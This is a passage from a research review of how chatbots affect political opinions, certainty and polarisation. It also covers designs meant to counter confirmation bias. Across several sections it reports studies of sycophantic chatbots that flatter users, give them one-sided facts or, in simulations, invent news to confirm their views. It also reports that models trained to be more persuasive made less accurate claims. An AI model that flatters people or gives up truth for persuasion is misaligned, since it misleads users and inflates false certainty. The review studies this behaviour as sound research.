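Suppose two users start at 9 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each moves a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's position. If the chatbot takes a position of 6 with both, they move to 8.4 and 2.0, and the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 6.4. If the chatbot is sycophantic and takes a position of 8 with the first user and 3 with the second, they move to 8.8 and 1.4, and the gap still shrinks, to 7.4. With this formula, the two users can move apart only if the chatbot's replies are further apart than the users were at the start.

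The simulation provides evidence that chatbots' replies to hardliners are on average more moderate than the hardliners themselves, even when the chatbots know the users' politics. This fits Timoneda's experiment, in which GPT-5.5 gave strong conservatives a compromise on abortion instead of their own view. But the simulation assumes the effect on users by giving the chatbot's reply a weight of 20%. If the true weight is 2%, the shift in users' views is a tenth of the size, and if it is zero, there is no shift.

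Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% figure has no proper basis. The article cited a study of AI persuasion in the journal Science, but that study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, so its results do not imply that users in general move a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot says. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues strengthens this objection, because it found a substantial effect with such instructions and none without them.

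The formula also gives equal weight to replies the user likes and dislikes, so it assumes that people have no confirmation bias. Real people may skim the opposing arguments, or become annoyed like some of the Trump supporters in the study by Potter and colleagues. Unlike a simulation with a fixed formula, a trial lets researchers ask people how they responded to an answer and use a control group to see what would have happened without it.

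### The argument that chatbots moderate public opinion

Burn-Murdoch's analysis is part of a wider argument that the journalist Dylan Matthews and the philosopher Dan Williams also made in 2026. Matthews calls language models an "epistemically converging" technology, meaning that they bring people's views of reality closer together, whereas social media drove them apart. Hvylya reports that Williams expects language models to move public debate back towards evidence and expertise without censorship.

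Kotran (2026) argues in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that chatbots have become a routine source of information, with a quarter of US adults using them daily. Many people had come to rely on social media feeds, which reward engagement instead of accuracy. AI companies, in Kotran's account, make their models primarily for businesses, and lawyers or bankers have no use for a model that gets its facts wrong. Kotran therefore expects people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed to get better information and less material from the political fringe.

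The argument that chatbots could make people's beliefs more alike is most convincing on settled questions. Most of the models Timoneda tested gave climate sceptics and people who accept the evidence nearly the same answer, and participants in the AI Security Institute's trials became better informed. If millions of people with different views get the same accurate answer to a question and believe it, their beliefs should converge.

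Critics usually reply that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. Rosen-Birch says the Financial Times article ignores this, though according to Hvylya the analysis did allow for chatbots that know the user's politics. The Algorithms+Elections Project found some evidence for the criticism in real accounts, where ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. This small tilt weakens the argument that chatbots moderate users' views but doesn't refute it, because an answer can lean towards a user and still be more moderate than the user is. The criticism would succeed if chatbots regularly took more extreme positions than their users, or if their agreement made people more certain.

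A better reply is that chatbots may not be replacing social media, which the argument compares them with. Someone who asks ChatGPT about immigration might otherwise have used a search engine, and the AI Security Institute's results suggest this would have made little difference. Someone who would otherwise have read Wikipedia might end up slightly more liberal, going by the Yale results. A person who adds a chatbot to two hours of social media a day still sees the feed. None of these studies measured what people gave up when they began using chatbots. Many users may also ask about politics too rarely for it to matter, as Zu's analysis of public conversations suggests.

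People may also disagree about whether this kind of moderation is desirable. According to Hvylya, Williams argues that language models move opinion away from populist narratives and towards expert consensus. Such a shift would make beliefs about vaccine safety more accurate. But experts have no special authority over the values involved in deciding how many immigrants to admit, so a populist could fairly call the same shift on that question political influence. If conservatives mostly choose Grok and liberals mostly choose ChatGPT, the two groups may also converge on different middle positions.

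### The missing long-term evidence

The experiments above all measured beliefs within a single session or soon after it, but people use chatbots for years. Luettgau and colleagues say that field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes are extremely sparse, and AISI lists long-term effects as a subject for future research.

Longer trials have measured other outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly varied how people communicated with the chatbot and what kind of conversation they had. They measured psychological and social outcomes such as emotional dependence, but not political beliefs. The assigned conditions made no clear difference on average, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.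 The eight-day study by Mittal and colleagues tested knowledge of nutrition.

The contrast between the assigned conditions and voluntary use in the four-week trial shows why surveying heavy users would not be enough. If people who talk politics with a chatbot every day hold more extreme views after six months, the chatbot may have changed their views, or people whose views were already hardening may have sought it out. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign people at random, for example by paying some to ask a chatbot about the news and others to keep to their usual sources.

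Researchers would also need to ask both groups about their beliefs several times, report the changes separately for each side, and keep the conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project has shown that people will let researchers collect political answers through their own accounts, but it involved only 160 users over four days. A belief trial using a simple comparison would need about 800 people in each group, and more if many dropped out, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the default summaries in the Yale experiment.

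Companies also change their models while such a study is running. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes asking models the same political questions every day or week and keeping a public record of the answers. This would reveal changes that companies do not announce, and researchers could check whether users' beliefs shifted afterwards. If in March a company changed how its chatbot discussed immigration, researchers could compare the shift in its users' views with the shift among people who used a different chatbot. They would need to have surveyed both groups before March, because the record would cover only the chatbots' answers.

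## What an agreeable chatbot does to certainty and extremity

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a new housing policy will lower rents, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. They mention this to a chatbot, and it offers three supporting points. The person treats each one as independent evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the policy works as if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief, they multiply their odds by two for each point:

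1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12

Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of about 92%. The arithmetic is right, but the person may have misjudged the evidence. If the chatbot would have found three points for whichever view they expressed, it was just as likely to find three supporting points whether the policy works or fails. Each point therefore multiplies the odds by one, and the probability should stay at 60%.

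Someone who starts at 40% and gets three arguments against the policy makes the same mistake in the other direction and ends at about 8%. Neither person has learned anything about rents, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 85.

### Models of a user who trusts the chatbot

Batista and Griffiths (2026) present a general model of this mistake in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A person sees a little evidence, forms a guess that fits it and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores the guess and gives examples of the world as it is, so over many rounds the person's beliefs approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples of how the world would look if the guess were right. The person doesn't know this and updates their beliefs as if the examples were fresh evidence.

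Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such people, belief in each hypothesis stays exactly the same. People's guesses follow their beliefs and the chatbot's examples follow their guesses, so the examples overall match what the group already expected. Individuals still change a great deal. If 100 people each think a claim is 60% likely, about 60 will tell the chatbot that it is true and 40 that it is false. After enough rounds, the 60 are almost certain that it is true and the 40 are almost certain that it is false, but average belief is still 60%.

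This person has no confirmation bias and reasons correctly, but from a false assumption about where the examples come from. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain reports of people who came out of long chatbot conversations dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs.

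The simulated user starts at 50% on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, chosen at random in line with their current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of news. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the news. Each report shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so the user becomes more than 99% confident in a falsehood once reports supporting it outnumber those against it by 12.

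This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. A chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies still produced significantly more such cases than an impartial one.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies, the first of which was to limit the chatbot to true news. This reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true stories to report. If a study finds no link between vaccines and autism on the same day that a child has a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot, the chatbot tells a worried user about the reaction.

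The second remedy was to warn users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Warned users reached false certainty much less often, but they had to work out from the chatbot's replies how sycophantic it was. This was fairly easy when it usually flattered them, but a chatbot that did so up to half the time still misled some of them. For warned users, a truthful but selective chatbot was more dangerous than one that made things up, perhaps because selection is harder to detect.

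Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This is doubtful, because an ideal reasoner gives every report its full weight, while a real person may ignore most of what a chatbot tells them. Someone who pays little attention will learn less from an honest chatbot, but a sycophantic one will also mislead them less. The simulation shows that false certainty doesn't require careless thinking, but not how often real users reach it.

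### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

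The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot. If someone guessed "up by two", the confirming version might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming version 2-8-14. Another version took random even numbers from a list, and the default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
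|---|---|---|
| Confirming the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Contradicting the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the default chatbot became more confident on average, though about 94% of them finished with a wrong answer. Those who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often and became much less confident. Their doubt was reasonable, since about 70% of them were still wrong.

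In a fifth version, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences. 11.8% of people found the rule, so praise did not obviously lead to worse results than the default chatbot, and the examples seem to have mattered more than the praise.

Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming versions were statistically equivalent. This claim is weak for discovery rates, because they counted any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and the default version's rate was only 5.9%.

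The puzzle also differs from a political question in that nobody has an emotional stake in a number sequence, and the chatbot was the only source of evidence. Batista and Griffiths say that strong existing beliefs could weaken the effect, but that it could also be stronger on political subjects, where companies train models to avoid giving offence.

### Conversations about gun control, abortion and immigration

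In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments on political attitudes with a total of 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, then gave both ratings again. One group used the chatbot without special instructions. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the person's perspective in a second group, and to question the person's beliefs and open them up to other views in a third. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal health care.

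Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

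The sycophantic chatbot moved people slightly further in the direction they already leaned, so it reinforced their views. On a 100-point scale, it would take someone from 80 to just under 83, far short of the near-certainty in the simulations. Participants gave their ratings only before and after one brief conversation, so the effect could grow with repeated use or fade within days.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts for their side, while others only validated or disagreed. Attitudes were more extreme after a sycophantic chatbot with facts than after a disagreeable one with facts. Without facts, extremity did not differ between the two. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drive extremity, while validation drives enjoyment.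 However, comparing the two chatbots can't show how much of the gap comes from the sycophantic one making attitudes more extreme and how much from the disagreeable one making them less extreme.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and judging an economic policy. Most tasks involved real payments.

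For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then made a final decision, either straight away or after about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary version was told to be friendly and concise. The more sycophantic version was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

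The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions:

change in polarisation = gap after chatting − gap without chatting

A positive number means the chatbot pushed the two groups apart. The gap is measured in standard deviations so that tasks with different scales can be combined.

| | Gap between the two groups | Change |
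|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1.03 | |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The two groups moved towards each other by similar amounts, and the estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even a marginally significant increase in polarisation was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom expected the chatbot to push people apart.

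Part of the effect may be an artefact of the three tasks that offered only two options. Someone who already favours one option can't choose it more strongly, so any change of mind narrows the gap. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of certainty, the average effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 in the same kind of analysis.

### How flattery can go with moderation

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. It flattered participants and agreed with them, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported their leaning, but 38% did not. For example, when one participant was leaning towards signing up for more paid counting jobs, the chatbot said this could boost their earnings, then warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected.

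An answer that mostly supports someone's view can still weaken it if they already knew the supporting points. Suppose a person has thought of three good reasons for a choice and puts the odds that it's right at 4 to 1, or 80%. The chatbot repeats those three reasons and adds two against the choice that the person hadn't considered, each of which should halve the odds. The repeated reasons should change nothing, since the person has already counted them, so the odds should fall to 1 to 1, or 50%, even though three of the answer's five reasons supported the choice.

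Conlon and Schwardmann favour this kind of explanation. They add that mild flattery may make people more willing to listen, and that people may discount the praise. The chatbot did seem to inform people, since errors on tasks with a correct answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The narrowing was not due to irritation with the flattery, because the more sycophantic chatbot would then have narrowed the gap further. With that version, in which 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning, the narrowing almost disappeared.

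People became more certain that they had made the best decision after using the ordinary chatbot, even though their decisions became less extreme. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but seems to have improved accuracy less. This is a mild form of the pattern in the number puzzle, where agreement raised people's confidence without helping them find the answer.

### Why the two sets of results differ

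The findings conflict less than they first seem to.

| Chatbot | Political attitudes (Rathje and colleagues) | Decisions (Conlon and Schwardmann) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No significant rise in extremity | Gap narrowed by 0.22 SD |
| Told to agree | Extremity rose by 2.68 points | No significant change |
| Told to challenge | Extremity fell by 2.28 points | Not tested |

An ordinary chatbot did not make people more extreme in either study, and in both, a chatbot instructed to agree produced worse results than one without that instruction. The studies disagree about how people who used a chatbot compared with those who did not discuss the subject with one.

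Politics is one possible reason. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but a moral question such as how to share money with a stranger does not divide people by party. Their policy task asked about an invented measure that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. Most participants had probably never thought about that trade-off, whereas an American who supports gun control has heard the opposing case for years. On a familiar issue, the chatbot's opposing points are less likely to be new, so they do less to moderate the user's view. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity.

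Another experiment gives this explanation only limited support. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Opinions moved away from neutral in 28.3% of discussions with the ordinary version, 28.0% with a mildly sycophantic one, 26.4% with a strongly sycophantic one and 19.0% with an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. Extra sycophancy therefore made no visible difference on these policy questions. But with only about 50 people per version and no group without a chatbot, the experiment could easily have missed a shift as small as the one Rathje and colleagues found.

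The difference between stated views and choices may matter too. People have nothing at stake when they give a rating, and may give a higher one simply because a pleasant conversation has made them feel assertive. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how sure people were that the right choice lay on the side they had first leaned towards. The ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on this measure (−0.05 standard deviations), much like the one in the political experiments. If the researchers had asked only for these ratings, they might have missed the narrowing.

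The content of the answers is the best-supported explanation. In the political experiments, agreeing and disagreeing chatbots had different effects only when they gave facts. Across the 30 decision tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted polarisation better than agreement or flattery did. A chatbot can therefore harden a user's view without praising them if it selects only supporting facts. It can also moderate the view of a user it praises, if it gives them new information on both sides.

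None of these experiments tested real choices on a polarised topic. Researchers could do so by letting people discuss gun control with a chatbot and then divide a donation between campaigns on each side.

### Whether users notice and prefer agreement

Users seem to be poor at spotting a bias in their own favour. Participants in the political experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Sharma and colleagues found much the same in their search experiments, with tools built to agree or disagree. Knowing about the problem may not help much. In the decision experiment, people who named sycophancy as a major drawback of AI responded to the ordinary chatbot about as others did.

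People also tend to like agreement. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. In three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants were more convinced that they had been right after a single interaction with a sycophantic AI. They also trusted and preferred such models. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a majority preferred a sycophantic AI to a neutral one that presented several perspectives, because it made them feel understood and not because its advice was better.

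This does not mean that people want as much agreement as possible. Participants in the decision experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Naveed and Fain likewise found no significant advantage for their sycophantic versions over the ordinary one, while the objective version did worse:

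| Average rating out of 5 | Ordinary | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.41 | 3.76 |
| Trust | 4.26 | 3.73 |

Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most users want. On one set of test questions, the ordinary version sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 54 other models and found that every one gave more supporting than opposing points, with no clear trend since 2024. A company that relies on user ratings therefore has little reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic, and its ratings may fall if it makes the chatbot less so.

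Participants may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. It had instructions to remain respectful, but participants still rated it much less respectful than the others. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or the way the chatbot did it.

Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale during the discussions, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. A person who wants a chatbot to make them reconsider may therefore be more likely to get that from an objective one, the kind users rate worst.

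### What users report about their own certainty

The broadest evidence on certainty is self-reported. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* presents a survey on the psychological effects of AI, including changes in people's certainty about their core beliefs. Slachmuijlder (2026), in *Designed to Agree*, reports that the survey covered more than 2,000 people in 70 countries. Respondents were nearly three times as likely to say that social media made them doubt their beliefs as to say that AI did, and 77% wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and corrections. A reader's comment on the project's blog, a much weaker source, says 44.5% felt more certain after using AI.

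The project's *How the World Lives with AI* goes further, claiming that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media. Self-reports can't establish this, because people may not know what changed their minds and because they use the two technologies for different things. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form has little reason to question their beliefs, while someone who reads a hostile reply on social media may feel challenged and come away more convinced.

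Feeling more certain can also be justified, since a person who has just learned the right answer should be more certain of it. The ordinary chatbot in the decision experiment raised both certainty and accuracy. To tell justified certainty from false confidence, a survey would have to ask people which beliefs they had become more certain of, and then check whether those beliefs were true.

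## Whether chatbots can be designed to weaken confirmation bias

If one-sided facts harden people's views, a chatbot that supplies the missing side might soften them. Researchers have tried several designs, from conversations that rebut conspiracy theories to a short warning before a chat begins. Some are meant to make beliefs more accurate, some to make them less extreme, and some to help people weigh evidence more fairly, and a design that helps with one of these aims can work against another.

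Suppose someone rates the claim that the moon landings were faked at 80, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A chatbot that moves them to 50 makes their belief more accurate and less extreme. If it moves them to 5 instead, their belief becomes even more accurate but also more extreme than it was at 80, because 5 is 45 points from the middle of the scale and 80 is only 30. A chatbot that draws everyone towards the middle would make the belief of someone who starts at 5 less extreme but also less accurate.

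Fair weighing concerns how people judge evidence, not where they end up. Researchers could test it by showing people two equally good studies with opposite findings and asking them to rate the quality of each:

bias = rating of the study that agrees with them − rating of the study that disagrees

A design weakens confirmation bias if it shrinks this gap. Most trials of chatbots designed to change minds instead measure opinions, feelings about opponents or trust, so they provide only indirect evidence about confirmation bias.

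### Rebutting conspiracy theories with facts

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A model turned each description into a single statement, and the participant rated it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to the participant's evidence over several messages, and the participant rated the statement again.

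Belief in the conspiracy theory under discussion fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. A fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and 0.8% as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

Many psychologists had thought that facts could do little against such beliefs, because people hold them to meet emotional or social needs. The chatbot offered facts, but it was also patient, polite and apparently neutral, and it wrote at length. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out which ones mattered.

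| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | Chatbot instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Shorter answers | 13.8 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Advance notice that the AI would try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| 1 | No facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
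| 2 | One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Removing facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, reducing it by about two thirds. This version of the chatbot still told people that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief still fell by 3.8 points, but some of that may be chance drift, since people who chatted about an unrelated subject in the second experiment also moved by 1.4 points.

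The version with shorter answers used about half as many words and a third fewer claims, but belief fell at least as much. When instructed to be brief, the model mostly kept its evidence and cut its friendly remarks. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons produced about 79% of the standard effect. These results suggest that the dialogues work mainly because people get relevant evidence they hadn't seen or taken seriously before. A long exchange and a warm manner are not necessary, though either may help a little. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is more than half the standard effect.

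"Facts" here includes sources, logical arguments and specific details, all of which the no-facts version lacked, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

The source of the evidence seems to matter less. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI, rather than because of it.

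Most participants still leaned towards their theory at the end. Among those in the second experiment who started above the midpoint, 23% finished below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% after discussing something else. The effect was smaller, at 10.7 points, among people whose trust in AI was well below average. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland thesis, reports a median change of zero, but the study was very small, so it is weak evidence that election beliefs are harder to change.

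This is the best-supported design for the first aim, accuracy. There is less reason to think that it makes people weigh evidence more fairly. About 12 days after one of the 2024 experiments, participants answered questions about how willing they were to revise their beliefs when evidence contradicted them. *Just the Facts* reports that people who had discussed their conspiracy theory scored almost the same as the control group (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations), even though they had changed their minds about the theory. A questionnaire may miss changes in how people treat real evidence, but these results don't show that participants would look for opposing views on their own next time.

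### Moving people towards the middle

In the search experiments by Sharma and colleagues, a chat tool that took the opposite side had no significant effect on attitudes. A chatbot with more definite instructions did better in Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025). In December 2024, 811 Americans rated their support for US aid to Ukraine from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter left out people who chose the middle option (keep support at its current level). The rest could talk to GPT-4o for six minutes.

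The chatbot tried to move half of the participants to the middle with arguments that Walter had checked for accuracy, using one set for people who wanted less aid and another for people who wanted more. With the other half, it discussed the subject while trying to make them feel validated and more confident in their opinion.

Walter reports that the first chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points. This is based on an estimate that its users finished 0.39 points closer to the middle than the comparison group, on a scale where nobody could start more than 3 points away. If they started about 1.9 points from the middle, as the persuaders in Walter's later experiment did, 0.39 points is about a fifth of that distance. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, and did not change in the comparison group, so the result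 is unlikely to have come from the validating chatbot driving people apart.

The effect was still significant a month later, when 70% of the participants answered the same question in a survey disguised as an unrelated study. But the large majority had not changed their opinion at all, so the average reflects larger changes among a minority. Participants also enjoyed and trusted the persuasive chatbot less than the validating one. They said they understood people on the other side better, but their feelings towards them did not become significantly warmer.

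A second experiment, on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants, compared the chatbot with a plain list of the same arguments and with a human persuader, who could earn a dollar for changing the other person's opinion. Walter reports that all three reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them, although the change with human persuaders was not significant on its own. Because Walter had again left out people in the middle of the scale, some ratings would tend to move towards it by chance alone. The experiment had no untreated control group to measure that movement, so the true effects may be smaller.

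The list of arguments did at least as well as the chatbot, which fits the results on conspiracy theories. Within the chatbot conversations, each additional argument was associated with about 0.1 points less movement towards the middle. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot may have used more arguments with people who were harder to persuade. Walter suggests that the extra arguments added little new information.

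This design serves the second aim, making beliefs less extreme, but does not necessarily serve the first. Keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level is the option Walter placed at the centre of the scale, which does not make it the most accurate position.

### When persuasion reduces accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, 2025) found that where further training and better instructions made models more persuasive, they also made the models' factual claims less accurate. The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%.

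According to *Just the Facts*, the most effective instruction in those trials was to use large quantities of facts and evidence. One plausible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model has a limited number of well-established facts for a given side, and adds doubtful ones when those run out. A chatbot that rebuts a conspiracy theory has an easier task, because most of the evidence is against the theory. It also doesn't need to give long answers, since shorter ones worked about as well.

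The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, but it is a good reason not to judge a corrective chatbot by how much it changes people's beliefs. If a company rewarded its model for the amount of belief change, training could favour claims that sound like evidence over claims that are true. The company would have to check separately whether the claims were true, even when they supported the right conclusion.

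### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

People can also be wrong about what others believe. A Democrat may assume that every Republican disagrees with her about tariffs, and give less weight to what Republicans say about them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could weaken such assumptions. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each wrote about a political issue they cared about and then discussed it with GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant's position.

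The table compares the two surprising combinations with a chatbot that was from the person's own party and agreed with them. The first three outcomes are on 100-point scales, and satisfaction is on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Outcome | Ally who disagreed | Opponent who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in warmth between own party and other party | −3.1 | −5.3 |
| Warmth towards own party | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Gap people saw between the parties on the issue | −4.6 | −9.6 |
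| Satisfaction with the conversation | −0.8 | −0.3 |

Both designs narrowed the gap in warmth, but an opponent who agreed made people feel warmer towards the other party, while an ally who disagreed mainly made them cooler towards their own. Both changes count as less polarisation, though few people would aim for the second. Among Republicans, only the opponent who agreed had significant effects.

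Participants' own positions did not become more or less extreme in any group. The more effective chatbot had agreed with them, so it gave them no reason to reconsider the issue. It may have corrected a false belief about their opponents, though the researchers did not compare people's guesses with what each party's supporters think. These changes concern how people see one another, not how fairly they weigh arguments about tariffs or abortion.

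Nearly all the effects had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, but people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from their position. Kim and colleagues think repeated conversations might produce lasting change, but they tested only one conversation per person.

### Debate and the search for common ground

Teachers sometimes ask students to argue for a position they reject, hoping that finding its best arguments will open their minds. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tried this with GPT-5.1. Of their 527 American participants, 469 argued with the chatbot about a subject such as postal voting, and 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers randomly assigned people to defend their own view or argue against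 it. The chatbot always took the other side, either as an opponent trying to win a debate or as a partner looking for common ground.

People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than the devil's advocates did (by 0.20 standard deviations), and their feelings about opponents improved more (by 0.21). Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite, based on classroom research. The likely reason for the result is that people read the chatbot's arguments as well as writing their own. A supporter of postal voting who defended it read good arguments against it, while a supporter who had to argue against it read a polished defence of what they already believed. Devil's advocates who argued with the chatbot also reported less understanding of the other side than those who wrote an essay alone.

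For people defending their own view, it made no significant difference whether the chatbot debated them or looked for common ground. For people playing devil's advocate, looking for common ground improved feelings about opponents by 0.26 standard deviations more than debate did. A friendly tone therefore helped most when the task was already difficult. A simpler product design would let users defend what they believe and have the chatbot answer with the best opposing case.

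When 350 participants returned two weeks later, hostility towards opponents had rebounded, although the questions then concerned opponents on a new issue. The devil's advocates scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about seeing other people's points of view than they had at the end of the first session. If this improvement is real, it is closer to fair weighing than a change of opinion is. But the researchers had not planned the analysis, they tested many outcomes, and only 10 essay writers were available for comparison.

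### Presenting several viewpoints

A chatbot can present both sides of an issue without trying to persuade people. Leung and Urminsky found that, for ordinary questions, broader answers shifted average beliefs about ageing. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on people who might be expected to reject it. Their chatbot, Infobot, displayed eight headlines about climate change in random order. Four led to mainstream articles, and four to articles that opposed climate action or described climate change as a plot. Users had to read at least four summaries.

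The first study compared 84 Americans with strong general conspiracy beliefs and 93 with weak ones. The two groups differed little on climate change, so the researchers ran a second study with 23 people who believed conspiracy theories about the climate and 35 who did not. In both studies, the believers trusted Infobot more and were more interested in using it again, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less.

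*News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both groups in the first study opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles. But people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent significantly less time reading the mainstream ones. This suggests that some selective exposure had shifted from which articles people opened to how long they read them, so a count of opened articles alone would make it seem that Infobot had overcome it.

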